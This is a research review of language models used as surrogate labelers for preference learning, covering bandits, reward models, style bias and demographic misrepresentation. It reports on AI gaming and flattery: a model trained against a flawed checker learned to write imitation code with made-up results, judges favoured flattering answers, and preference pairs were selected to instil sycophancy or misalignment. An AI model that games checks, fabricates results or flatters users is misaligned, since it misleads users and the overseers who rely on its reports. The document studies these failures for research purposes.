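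Replacing labels with random answers is a weaker form of flipping them. When there are only two options, a random answer matches the original label half the time, so replacing 70% of the labels reverses only 35% of all labels, chosen at random. In the flipping experiment, the warm start was still ahead at 30% and 40%, so it should also be ahead at 35%. The random-answer test never crossed the threshold because it reversed too few labels. Even replacing every label would only bring the flip rate to 50%.

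The contrast between the two experiments is therefore not evidence about random and systematic error. When fewer than half the labels are reversed, the reversals are just random label errors. A real surrogate's bias looks different. For example, it might reverse nearly all the choices in which an older person prefers a vaccine with fewer side effects and leave the other choices unchanged. The overall error rate could then be 5%, far below any threshold in the flipping experiment, while older people get the wrong vaccine almost every time. So the result doesn't show that every surrogate that is wrong less than 40% of the time is safe to use. Bayley and colleagues acknowledge that real errors depend on context and that their way of corrupting labels may misrepresent those errors.

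### Is B₀ a good measure of risk?

To calculate B₀ one needs the true human weights, which nobody knows. Bayley and colleagues substituted weights fitted to the real survey answers and got an estimate for each surrogate on each survey:

| Survey | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 44.4 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 62.3 |
| Immigration | 56.2 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 56.9 |
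| Travel | 26.9 | 28.1 | 28.2 | 28.9 |

On every survey, the surrogates with a lower estimated B₀ reduced regret by more. Three of the four immigration results lie within half a point of each other, but their order is the same with 1,000 and 3,000 labels, so it is less likely to be luck. Across the three surveys and three sample sizes, ranking the four surrogates by B₀ gives the right order eight times out of nine. The exception is vaccines with 1,000 labels, where GPT-3.5 did better than Llama. This is a good record, although the sample sizes may share some of their labels, so these aren't nine independent tests.

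It is a record of ranking surrogates, though, and a developer usually wants to know whether to use one at all, which can't be determined from these numbers. Qwen had a B₀ of 62.3 on vaccines and lowered regret by 7%, but on travel it had a B₀ of 28.9 and raised regret. The scale of B₀ depends on the survey's features and the amount of synthetic data, so no single cut-off works everywhere.

A cold-started bandit also has a prior error. It starts with every weight at zero, so its error is the length of θ*. Bayley and colleagues argue that, in theory, a warm start is better whenever its own prior error, B₀, is smaller than that length. They did not estimate the length of θ*, so they did not check whether any of their surrogates met the condition.

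It seems unlikely that any surrogate met the condition. In the two-attribute example, the length of θ* is √(0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.36. Sampling noise alone gives a B₀ of about 0.7, so even a surrogate with perfectly human preferences would fail. The condition is also far too strict about reversed labels. For features that vary by one unit, it allows a flip rate of at most 1/(2√N), which is 0.5% with 10,000 labels. In the vaccine experiment, the warm start was still ahead at a flip rate of 40%. The condition implies that the tolerable flip rate falls as the synthetic sample grows, but in the experiment the warm start fell behind between 40% and 50% at all three sample sizes. The simpler argument from 1 − 2p, where p is the flip rate, fits these results better because it predicts a limit near 50% whatever the sample size.

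The condition is strict because it compares B₀ with its cold-start counterpart but leaves out the square root that multiplies each in the bound. With 10,000 labels, that square root starts out about a hundred times smaller for the warm start. For the surrogate that ignores duration, the initial error on an option one unit long is at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, against 0.36 × 1 = 0.36 for the cold start. The warm start therefore begins with the tighter bound, even with a blind spot. The cold start catches up later because its square root shrinks quickly as real choices come in, while the warm start's barely changes until there are thousands of them.

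Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, raise a more general objection to summing up the mismatch in one number. They construct three bandit problems with identical earlier data and the same upper limit on the distance between the old weights and the true ones. In one, a fixed choice is always right, so regret is zero. The other two have different best options, and no algorithm can avoid regret on both. Since the limit is the same in all three, a developer can't use it to tell whether their problem is easy or hard.

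Their proof uses an unweighted distance. B₀ is more refined because it weights each direction by the amount of synthetic data, but a direction with a lot of synthetic data may not matter for real choices, as the shrunken vaccine weights showed. Han and colleagues propose giving each direction its own limit on how wrong the earlier data might be. Their algorithm keeps two upper estimates of every option's reward, one from real data only and one that also uses the earlier data, and uses the lower of the two. If the limits are valid, misleading earlier data can't make the algorithm's worst-case guarantee worse than that of a standard bandit without the data. The limits can also be learned from the real data as it arrives, but the algorithm must then be more cautious.

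To be useful as a warning sign before launch, B₀ also has to work with a small human sample. The estimates in the table used the human answers to the full surveys, and a developer who already had all those answers would hardly need a surrogate.

### Did GPT-3.5 change, or did the experiment?

Bayley and colleagues collected GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels twice, in January–February 2025 and again in September–October. The earlier labels generally worked better:

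| Survey and number of labels | Early 2025 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, 1,000 | 17.57 ± 4.29% | 7.20 ± 1.33% |
| Vaccines, 10,000 | 9.45 ± 1.17% | 9.45 ± 1.17% |
| Immigration, 1,000 | 13.03 ± 2.37% | 0.91 ± 0.75% |
| Immigration, 10,000 | 4.03 ± 1.22% | 0.04 ± 2.22% |
| Travel, 10,000 | 4.11 ± 1.01% | 2.63 ± 0.76% |

They attribute the difference to "alignment drift", meaning that revisions to the model moved its simulated preferences away from people's. If that is right, a developer who validates a surrogate one month can't rely on the result the next. There are several reasons to doubt this explanation.

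To begin with, the two vaccine results for 10,000 labels are identical to the second decimal place, and so are their intervals. The same is true of the results with 30% and 50% of those labels reversed. Two separate collections of labels would not produce this. Probably the same runs appear in both tables, in which case there is no comparison at that sample size. (The main results contain another suspicious match. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o have the same immigration result, −4.60 ± 2.73%, with 10,000 labels and half of them reversed.)

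OpenAI's records don't show a revision either. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced that the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" would soon switch to version 0125. The switch happened about a year before the first collection, and OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page lists no versions from 2025. Unless the experimenters asked for different versions by name, they probably used the same one both times. OpenAI could still have changed how it ran the model, and the study identifies the versions only by date of access.

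Labels with 50% reversed are coin tosses whichever model version produced the originals, so the two collections should give about the same result. On immigration with 10,000 labels, however, regret rose by 17.33 ± 3.50% for the early collection and 4.60 ± 2.73% for the later one. A change in the model's preferences cannot explain this gap of nearly 13 points, which is larger than any difference the study attributes to drift.

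The effect of the coin tosses also varies too much between surrogates. On travel with 10,000 labels, they lowered regret by 1.12 ± 1.10% when the original labels came from GPT-4o and raised it by 7.19 ± 1.35% when they came from Llama. One possible explanation is that the ten runs behind each average shared a single set of corrupted labels. The intervals would then omit the variation from drawing that set and be too narrow throughout the study. This would matter most for the small effects, including the harm from Qwen's labels on travel. The large effects on vaccines are much more reliable, because all four surrogates produced them at every sample size.

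### Language models and the same factor

The factor 1 − 2p also turns up when developers train language models. In one common method, a program or another model marks each answer as right or wrong, and reinforcement learning favours the kinds of answer that pass. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of what happens when the marking is faulty. If the checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, purely at random, the training signal shrinks by

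J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

When both rates equal p, J is 1 − 2p. In theory, the model learns more slowly when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative, as the bandit did on either side of 50%.

Some experiments support this theory. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the marks on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the marks were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning. In another study, reversing 10% of individual marks lowered performance by 3 to 5 points. Random errors do lasting harm more often in these experiments than the simple theory suggests, partly because training runs have a fixed length and may stop before the model catches up.

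Systematic errors can do much more damage when the learner is a language model than when it is a bandit, which chooses from the options it is given. A language model writes its own answers and can learn to produce the ones that the checker gets wrong. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker with controlled errors. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final score. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and mostly kept doing the sums properly, but it stopped improving at 64%, compared with 86% for a model trained with a correct checker. When the word was "python", the model began to write imitation computer code with made-up results, and its score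 fell below 1%.

The share of wrong answers that the checker accepted at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. That share can be very low at first, because few answers contain the word, and then rise as the model learns that the checker accepts answers containing it. An audit of the checker before training would miss the increase.

Not every systematic error had such effects. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject correct answers in a particular format, the model switched to another and did almost as well as with a correct checker. A consistent error is harmless if the learner can avoid it without giving up anything that matters. A bandit whose surrogate ignores duration can't do this, because it would have to go against its own estimates to recommend the longer-lasting vaccine.

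### Reward models trained on faulty labels

Egashira's checkers judged answers as right or wrong. Preference labels are closer to the bandit's situation, and a reward model can also learn from them when many contain random errors. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The relationship between the amount of data and the reward model's performance kept the same form, but it seemed to become clear only with more comparisons.

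The noise in that experiment followed the Bradley–Terry model, so the errors were concentrated in pairs of nearly equal quality. That concentration matters less than how often each pair is mislabeled. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public set of human preference labels and reversed 30% of them in two ways. Reversing the pairs with the clearest preferences left the models largely intact, but reversing those with the weakest preferences nearly destroyed the signal. In the second case, the smaller of the two models reversed its ranking of 40% of pairs, almost as many as after random reversal of half of all labels.

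The two studies seem to disagree about errors in close pairs because they used different kinds of noise. Under Bradley–Terry noise, the better answer in a close pair still wins slightly more than half the time. Wu reversed every close pair, so the better answer never won. The total share of wrong labels is about the same, 34% and 30%, but only the Bradley–Terry errors average out.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) seems to point the other way. It found that reward models barely changed when raters' use of the scale shifted systematically, but gradually got worse as more labels were random. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy fell from 80% with a quarter of the labels random to 72% with three quarters random. The shift is probably harmless because raters who all overstate their preferences still prefer the same answers, just as a surrogate that rates every email two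 points too high still makes the same choices.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines errors that favour some answers over others, in this case made by human raters whose condition at the time affects their judgement. The paper argues that if raters consistently favour certain wording, the reward model will probably learn to reward it, and that evidence from other kinds of machine learning suggests a larger dataset won't reliably prevent this. The argument applies at least as well when a language model replaces the raters, because one model can supply every label, whereas human raters will differ among themselves.

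A reward model still has preferences when its training labels are purely random. After Wu reversed half of the labels at random, the smaller model had nothing to learn from them, but its scores still rose with the length of the answer. The correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels.

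## Which stylistic preferences are passed on?

Wu's experiment with purely random labels means that a reward model's preference for length doesn't prove that the preference came from a surrogate. Proving that a surrogate passed on a style requires showing that the surrogate favours the style more than people do, that a model trained on its labels also favours it, and that the final model writes more of it. No single study seems to measure all three for the same surrogate, and for some styles the evidence covers only one.

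| Style | Surrogate compared with people | Model trained on the surrogate's labels | Final model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually a stronger preference | No direct test | Longer, but also longer after human feedback |
| Lists and bold text | People like lists too; no shared test for bold | Strong preference for both in a reward model, but not in a chatbot | More of both, with reward models that partly had a planted bias |
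| Emoji | No test on the same answers | One chatbot preferred answers without them | No direct test |
| Confident tone | No test on the same answers | One chatbot preferred answers without it | No direct test |
| Flattery | Much stronger preference | No direct test | More of it, with reward models not traced to a surrogate |
| The surrogate's own style | Assumed from earlier work | Strong preference | No direct test |

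### Length

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test in which a small model wrote 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts and GPT-4 chose between pairs of them. When one answer was much longer, GPT-4 almost always chose it. The longer answers may simply have been better, so the researchers also compared GPT-4's choices with a public dataset of human choices between chatbot conversations. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer conversation and often disagreed when they had chosen the shorter one. The gap between the two agreement rates was 0.33 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for GPT-3.5.

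That gap probably overstates the bias, because ordinary disagreement also produces a gap. Suppose people and a surrogate each choose the longer conversation 60% of the time, but their choices are unrelated. The surrogate then agrees with people in 60% of the cases where they chose the longer conversation and 40% of the cases where they chose the shorter one. The gap is 0.2, even though the surrogate favors longer conversations no more than people do.

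For a cleaner comparison, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers so that one version was wordier, or had more of some other feature, while the rest stayed roughly the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged the same kinds of pairs, and they disagreed most with the human majority on length and vagueness.

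Pairs with tied ratings are another test, because any consistent preference between equally good answers is an excess. *AudioJudge* (2025) examined such pairs of spoken chatbot answers and found that every audio model it tested favoured the longer one. Ties were only about a fifth of the data, and the bias didn't change how the models ranked the chatbots. This is less reassuring for training than for a leaderboard, because a model in training can learn to write longer answers.

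Newer surrogates don't all have the same length bias. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five models tested favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. A developer who switches surrogates may therefore reverse the direction of the bias without noticing. All five models nearly always preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, so they could recognise when extra length was useful.

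Attempts to remove a preference for length can also reverse it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models wrong answers to school mathematics problems, correct answers of about 170 words, and versions of the correct answers padded to about 480 words. An older reward model did no better than chance when the answers were of ordinary length, but usually chose correctly when the right answer was padded. Several newer models did worse with padding and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Fein and colleagues link this to training data that developers had curated to discourage verbosity. Neither result shows what a reward model learns about length from a surrogate's labels alone.

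*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Google's comparison of AI and human feedback, found that models trained on either kind wrote longer answers than the model they started from. The AI labels may have lengthened the answers, but human labels did so too, so the result doesn't show that the models inherited a preference for length from the AI labeler in particular.

### Lists, bold text and emoji

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, studied formatting in labels, reward models and final outputs. They first compared datasets labelled by humans with datasets labelled by GPT-4, and concluded that GPT-4 typically has a stronger preference for length and formatting than people do, but their figures are less clear. The answers people preferred were 20% longer on average than the ones they rejected. For GPT-4 the difference was 36% in one dataset but only 13% in another, UltraFeedback.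 Exclamation marks were more common in the answers people preferred than in those they rejected, but slightly less common in the answers GPT-4 preferred in UltraFeedback.

The datasets contain different answers, so these differences may have little to do with who chose the preferred answers. The labelers' instructions may also matter. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had to score each answer on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions, which leaves less room for a general impression.

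For a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues removed one formatting feature at a time from existing answers and asked GPT-4 Turbo to choose between the two versions. It chose the version with bold text 90% of the time, the one with emoji 87% and the one with a list 76%. A judge with no preference would choose each version 50% of the time. Nobody showed these pairs to people, so we can't tell whether or by how much GPT-4 Turbo's preferences exceed theirs.

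Reward models may favor lists only slightly more than people do. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, four reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People chose it about as often, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. There is no such comparison for bold text or emoji.

A reward model can learn a formatting preference from a surrogate. Zhang and colleagues trained one on GPT-4's UltraFeedback scores, and it chose bold text in 89% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. When they removed every training answer that contained either feature, the figures fell to 57.5% and 51%. GPT-4's formatting preferences were weaker in UltraFeedback than in the other dataset, but they were enough to produce a strong preference in the reward model.

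The same labels don't always have this effect. Zephyr, a chatbot also trained on UltraFeedback, chose bold text only 37.5% of the time, lists 50% of the time and emoji 26.5% of the time. Its developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The training method may therefore affect how much a learner inherits of a surrogate's stylistic preferences.

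A reward model can learn a stylistic preference from very few labels if only the style can explain them. Zhang and colleagues added pairs in which the bold version always won to training data without formatted answers. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model chose bold text 88% of the time. Only the bold text could explain the labels in the added pairs, whereas the answers in ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once.

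They then used several reward models to train versions of Llama 3. Bold text and lists became more common in the outputs, even with the reward model whose training data contained no formatted answers. The increase was larger with online training, in which the reward model scores new answers that Llama 3 generates during training. One online round with 20,000 prompts had about as much effect as offline training with 60,000.

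The reward models in this last experiment had learned either from unformatted answers or from those answers plus the planted pairs. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with the reward model that had learned its preference from GPT-4's ordinary labels, so we can only assume that such a chatbot's outputs would shift in the same way.

### Confident and flattering answers

GPT-4 Turbo also chose answers with an affirmative tone 89% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' test. Zephyr, which learned from GPT-4's labels, chose them only 21% of the time, so it shows no sign of having inherited that preference. Fein and colleagues found a related bias against hedging in reward models when they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it, and their accuracy fell by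 an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. Training on such scores would reward a language model for sounding sure when it is wrong. But people may also dislike hedging, and the experiment included neither human judgements of these answers nor a reward model trained only on a surrogate's labels.

The evidence of excess is much stronger for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy, and compared a neutral answer with one that praised the user and agreed. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, while the three language models chose it about 75–85% of the time. The four reward models, trained on a public collection of preference data, did not favor flattery more than people did. Replacing that collection with labels from one of the language models might therefore introduce a bias, but Bharadwaj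 and colleagues did not test this by training a reward model on such labels.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The jargon result suggests that a reward model can exaggerate a small pattern in its labels. In a sample of the training data, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time. Across all five features, the average correlation between a feature and an answer being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

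### Answers that resemble the surrogate's own

Developers often use a large model's evaluations to train a smaller, cheaper judge. If the large model favours its own answers, the small one may learn to favour them too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, call this teacher preference bias. With GPT-4 as the teacher, they trained an open model, Mistral-7B, to reproduce GPT-4's written feedback on pairs of answers and its choice of the better answer in each pair. They trained a second copy of Mistral on GPT-3.5's evaluations of the same pairs.

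In the main test, each pair had a better answer from another model and a worse one from GPT-4, which had been told, for example, to stray off topic or make mistakes. Random guessing would pick the better answer half the time. Mistral picked it 32% of the time before training, 27% after learning from GPT-3.5 and 18% after learning from GPT-4. With a different training set, the judges trained by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 picked it 31% and 25% of the time. On ordinary answers, the judge trained by GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than the other one, so its lower scores don't simply reflect worse judgment.

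Even the untrained model failed this test, so much of the low score probably comes from how misleading the answers were, whoever wrote them. The difference between the two teachers is better evidence of an inherited preference.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the preference is passed on through the verdicts or the written feedback. They kept only the pairs where both teachers had picked the same winner, so the two judges learned from identical verdicts but different feedback. The GPT-4 judge still scored lower, at 18% against 23% with the first training set and 25% against 32% with the second, so the feedback must pass on some of the bias. In one example, GPT-4 gave credit for citations and depth in its feedback. In another, the trained judge praised an answer's vividness but missed that it was off topic.

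They conclude that the verdicts also pass on some of it, because the difference between the judges shrank when the verdicts were the same. But it shrank only with the first training set, from 9 points to 5. With the second, it grew slightly, from 6 points to 7. An ordinary reward model is trained only on the verdicts, so the study is weaker evidence about reward models than about judges that write out their reasoning.

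To reduce the bias, Liu and colleagues added an *assistant*, a smaller model with no special liking for GPT-4's answers. They tried GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B in this role. The method has three stages:

1. The assistant evaluates the same pairs as GPT-4. An auxiliary model learns from the pairs on which the two agree and then scores all the answers. Pairs in which the labelled winner isn't clearly ahead are dropped.
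2. The assistant lists the serious flaws in both answers and rewrites GPT-4's feedback to take account of them.
3. The judge trains on the remaining verdicts and the rewritten feedback.

With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the judge's score on the misleading answers rose from 18% to 39%, and its agreement with people on ordinary answers improved by about 1.5 points. Filtering the pairs without rewriting the feedback gave 27%, and rewriting without filtering gave 34%. The score depends heavily on how strict the filter is. A cut-off of 5 gave the 39%, while cut-offs of 0 and 10 gave 28% and 24%.

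The remedy is less impressive than the jump from 18% makes it seem. The judge still picked GPT-4's deliberately bad answer 61% of the time. With Qwen as the assistant, the score was 37%, but a judge trained on Qwen's evaluations alone scored 36%, so most of that improvement could come from relying less on GPT-4. The full method kept more of GPT-4's skill, agreeing with people on 61% of a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, compared with 57% for the judge trained by Qwen alone.

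Liu and colleagues tried their remedy only with GPT-4 as the teacher, and they didn't use their judges to train a chatbot. *Judging the Judges* found that more recent models differed in which company's answers they favoured, and didn't always favour their own company's. Fein and colleagues found that reward models raise or lower an answer's score depending on how closely it resembles particular language models' writing. A surrogate could therefore pass on a preference for some other model's style.

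### How a small tilt becomes a large shift

As Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, point out, reinforcement learning amplifies a reward model's errors instead of averaging over them. One can work out the size of the effect for the common training method that rewards high scores and penalises change. For a prompt x, it looks for the answer probabilities π that maximise

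average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here r is the reward, π_ref gives the starting model's probabilities, and the KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from them. A small β allows more movement. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, which requires r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

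π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

The trained model's odds of giving one answer rather than another are therefore the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β). Suppose the reward model gives lists an undeserved bonus of 0.1, and β is 0.05. The bonus multiplies the odds of a list by e², or about 7.4. If the starting model used lists in 10% of its answers and nothing else differed, the trained model would use them in 45%.

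A bonus of 0.1 is very hard to detect in the labels. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a list with this bonus wins 52.5% of comparisons against otherwise equal answers. An auditor would need about 1,500 such comparisons to clearly distinguish 52.5% from 50%.

The same rule amplifies real differences in quality, so the damage occurs where style and quality conflict. Suppose an answer is 0.05 points worse when written as a list. Correct rewards would multiply the odds of the list by 0.37. With the bonus, the list scores 0.05 points above the better answer and its odds are multiplied by 2.7, so the model learns to write the worse answer more often.

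The strength of the penalty matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.1 for DPO and started it at 0.01 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. If rewards were on the same scale, a bonus of 0.1 would multiply the odds by 2.7 under DPO and by about 22,000 under PPO. Training runs usually stop well short of the PPO optimum, but the calculation explains why a fixed reward model becomes less safe the harder one optimises against it.

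Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a particular habit grows. If a share p of the starting model's answers have the habit, the share changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among answers with the habit, m₀ is the average among the others, and Z is the average over all answers. A habit that the starting model almost never shows has little room to grow in this way. In the example above, lists would rise from 0.1% of answers to only 0.7%. The exponential also gives great weight to the highest scores, so a few flattering answers with very high rewards can make flattery more common even if flattering answers score lower on average.

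To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each question they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. The team then drew several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers increased agreement with the error on questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score, and reduced it on the rest.

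This research is about bias in human labels, but the formula is the same whoever supplies them. Shapira and colleagues suggest that AI feedback could help developers avoid the biases of human annotators. Whether it does so for flattery depends on the language model that replaces the annotators, since the three models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment favored flattery much more than people did.

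### People like long, well-formatted answers too

If people prefer lists, a labelling model should favour them too, and only the excess over human preference is inherited bias. This is a strong objection to much of the research on style, which often treats any preference rate other than 50% as an error. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that human judgements also reward length and agreement with the user's beliefs, and that a slight skew towards length in preference data becomes much larger during reinforcement learning.

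Suppose people value a list at 0.4 points and the surrogate values it at 0.5. Under the formula for the optimum, with β at 0.05, accurate human labels would multiply the odds of a list by about 3,000, and the surrogate's labels by about 22,000. The surrogate's extra 0.1 points account for a factor of 7.4, and the rest comes from amplifying a preference that people really have. A chatbot that puts everything in lists is not good evidence of inherited bias, because one trained on human labels might do the same.

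A surrogate can favour lists as often as people do on average and still make systematic errors, if it favours them for the wrong requests. People may want a list for a recipe, for example, but plain paragraphs for a letter of condolence. Only a comparison of the surrogate's choices with people's on the same answers can reveal these errors.

Another approach is to train one model on AI feedback and one on human feedback, then have people compare their outputs. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, human raters preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the human-feedback model. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the AI-feedback model to the human-feedback model 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. In a separate test, they judged 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback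 model and 64% for the starting model. Combining both kinds of feedback was no better than using human feedback alone.

If the surrogate's stylistic preferences had made the outputs much less appealing, the models trained on AI feedback should have lost these comparisons. The result limits how much overall harm the excess could have done, at least with those models and that amount of training. But each vote covers a whole answer, so better content can offset a fault in style. Raters who like long answers may also reward one that is too long.

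*HRLAIF* (2024) found that a model can also do better in overall votes despite a fault in substance. Feedback from ChatGPT made a model win more human comparisons, but ChatGPT's labels were less accurate for certain kinds of task, and the reward model trained on them was poor at judging whether answers were correct. Both comparisons used models that are now old, and neither separately measured people's preference for a particular style.

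### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A surrogate might also pass on a trait that seems unrelated to its labels. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described such an effect, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a model a favourite animal, had it write sequences of numbers and trained another model on them. The second model came to prefer the same animal, although the sequences contained no reference to it. That model learned to copy text written by the first, whereas a surrogate that only supplies preference labels contributes much less information, one choice per pair.

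In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge model can pass on a preference through its labels alone. A neutral model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge was a second copy instructed to love cats. The sequence whose probability rose most when the judge received this instruction was labelled the winner, and the one whose probability rose least was labelled the loser. The neutral model then trained on these pairs with DPO. On 82% of test questions, it gave more probability to cats than a model trained on the reversed labels did. The figure was 96% for lions but only 52% for pandas, which is close to chance.

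This labelling method was unusual because it relied on the judge's internal probabilities. When Magistrali and colleagues instead asked the judge to state which of two sequences it preferred, as developers normally would, the effect did not appear. The corresponding figures were 0%, 12% and 34%, all in the wrong direction. A judge with a trained-in preference reached 84% for lions but only 2% for cats. Subliminal transfer through preference labels is possible, but these tests don't establish it for ordinary written verdicts.

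Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect with scores instead of labels. Small models wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored them. Of 48 combinations of model, judge, text and animals, two failed a validity check and 17 showed clear transfer. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%, and there was only weak evidence that the models' answers changed. When Kim and Choi removed the part of the score that differed between judges with different favourites, the transfer disappeared in both combinations where they tried this.

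The judge's origin seems to matter. The judges that produced transfer were versions of the same model as the learner, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from larger judges or judges of another model family. NVIDIA built its judge for Nemotron 3 Ultra from a version of the Ultra model, which is closer to the same-model case, but there is no evidence that this judge passed on a hidden trait. Kim and Choi also tried judges with a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, transfer was clear in six of twelve combinations, but in two of them the learner moved away from the judge's preference.

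Using a different model family may not always prevent such transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a teacher model with a biasing prompt to search Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset, for pairs that would encourage flattery or misaligned behaviour. Several different models trained on the selected pairs showed more of the intended trait than models trained on random pairs. However, these pairs were chosen for their effect, whereas an ordinary surrogate labels whatever pairs it receives.

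## Whose preferences does the surrogate misrepresent, and does the learner repeat the error?

A surrogate's preference for long answers or bold text can affect everyone who uses a system trained on its labels. Its errors in predicting people's choices are less evenly spread, because it may predict one group well and another badly. Survey researchers have measured such errors by having language models fill in questionnaires on behalf of real respondents. Fewer experiments then train a system on the model's output and check how that system treats each group.

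### Three ways to get a group wrong

Suppose half of a charity's donors are younger people and half are older. Given a choice between a personal email and a formal one, 75% of the younger donors and 55% of the older ones would choose the personal email. A surrogate could get these shares wrong in three ways:

| Share choosing the personal email | Younger donors | Older donors | All donors |
|---|---|---|---|
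| Real donors | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| Surrogate that answers as one group | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Surrogate that flattens variation within groups | 97% | 95% | 96% |
| Surrogate that relies on a stereotype | 75% | 25% | 50% |

The surrogate that answers as one group gives the younger donors' preferences even when the question is about older donors. The one that flattens variation gives the majority's answer nearly every time, so its answers rarely reflect the 45% of older donors who prefer the formal email. The one that relies on the stereotype that older people like formality picks the formal email for older donors, although most of them prefer the other one.

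If a bandit knows only a donor's age, then of these three errors, only the stereotype makes it send older donors the wrong email. The other two make older donors' preference look too strong. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55% share puts the personal email ahead by 0.2 points, a 75% share by 1.1, and a 95% share by 2.9. If the emails also differ in length or in the amount they ask for, an inflated weight on style can override those differences.

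### One group's answer for everyone

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of Pew Research Center survey questions for comparing language models with groups of Americans. Researchers still use the questions, though the models of that time are now outdated. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) used 1,000 respondents and 63 questions about economic inequality from one of the Pew surveys, along with 1,513 Americans and 27 questions about national identity from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP). Each model received eight of a person's answers, with or without a demographic profile, and predicted that person's answer to another question. The study tested eleven open models on both surveys, and GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 on only the Pew survey.

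Without the profiles, between 22% and 51% of the open models' simulated answers would have to change to match the real totals for the whole sample. For a simple regression, the figure was about 2%. That is unsurprising, because the regression had learned from other people's answers to the same question, which a developer with a new question doesn't have.

The size of these errors doesn't show whose views the models gave instead, but a Pew Research Center test is more informative. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, created "digital twins" of Pew's panel members by giving a language model each person's profile and earlier answers. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially unreliable for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew also writes, in a summary of its own and others' research, that AI estimates represent Republican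 views less well than Democratic ones. A surrogate with this error would answer too much like a Democrat when asked about Americans in general.

The surrogate's lean may differ from subject to subject. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Boelaert and colleagues compared how language models and people answered opinion polls. The models' answers varied little and were systematically biased, but the bias changed from topic to topic, a pattern they call "machine bias". So a developer who finds that a surrogate resembles younger people on one subject can't assume that it does on another.

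### Too little variety within groups

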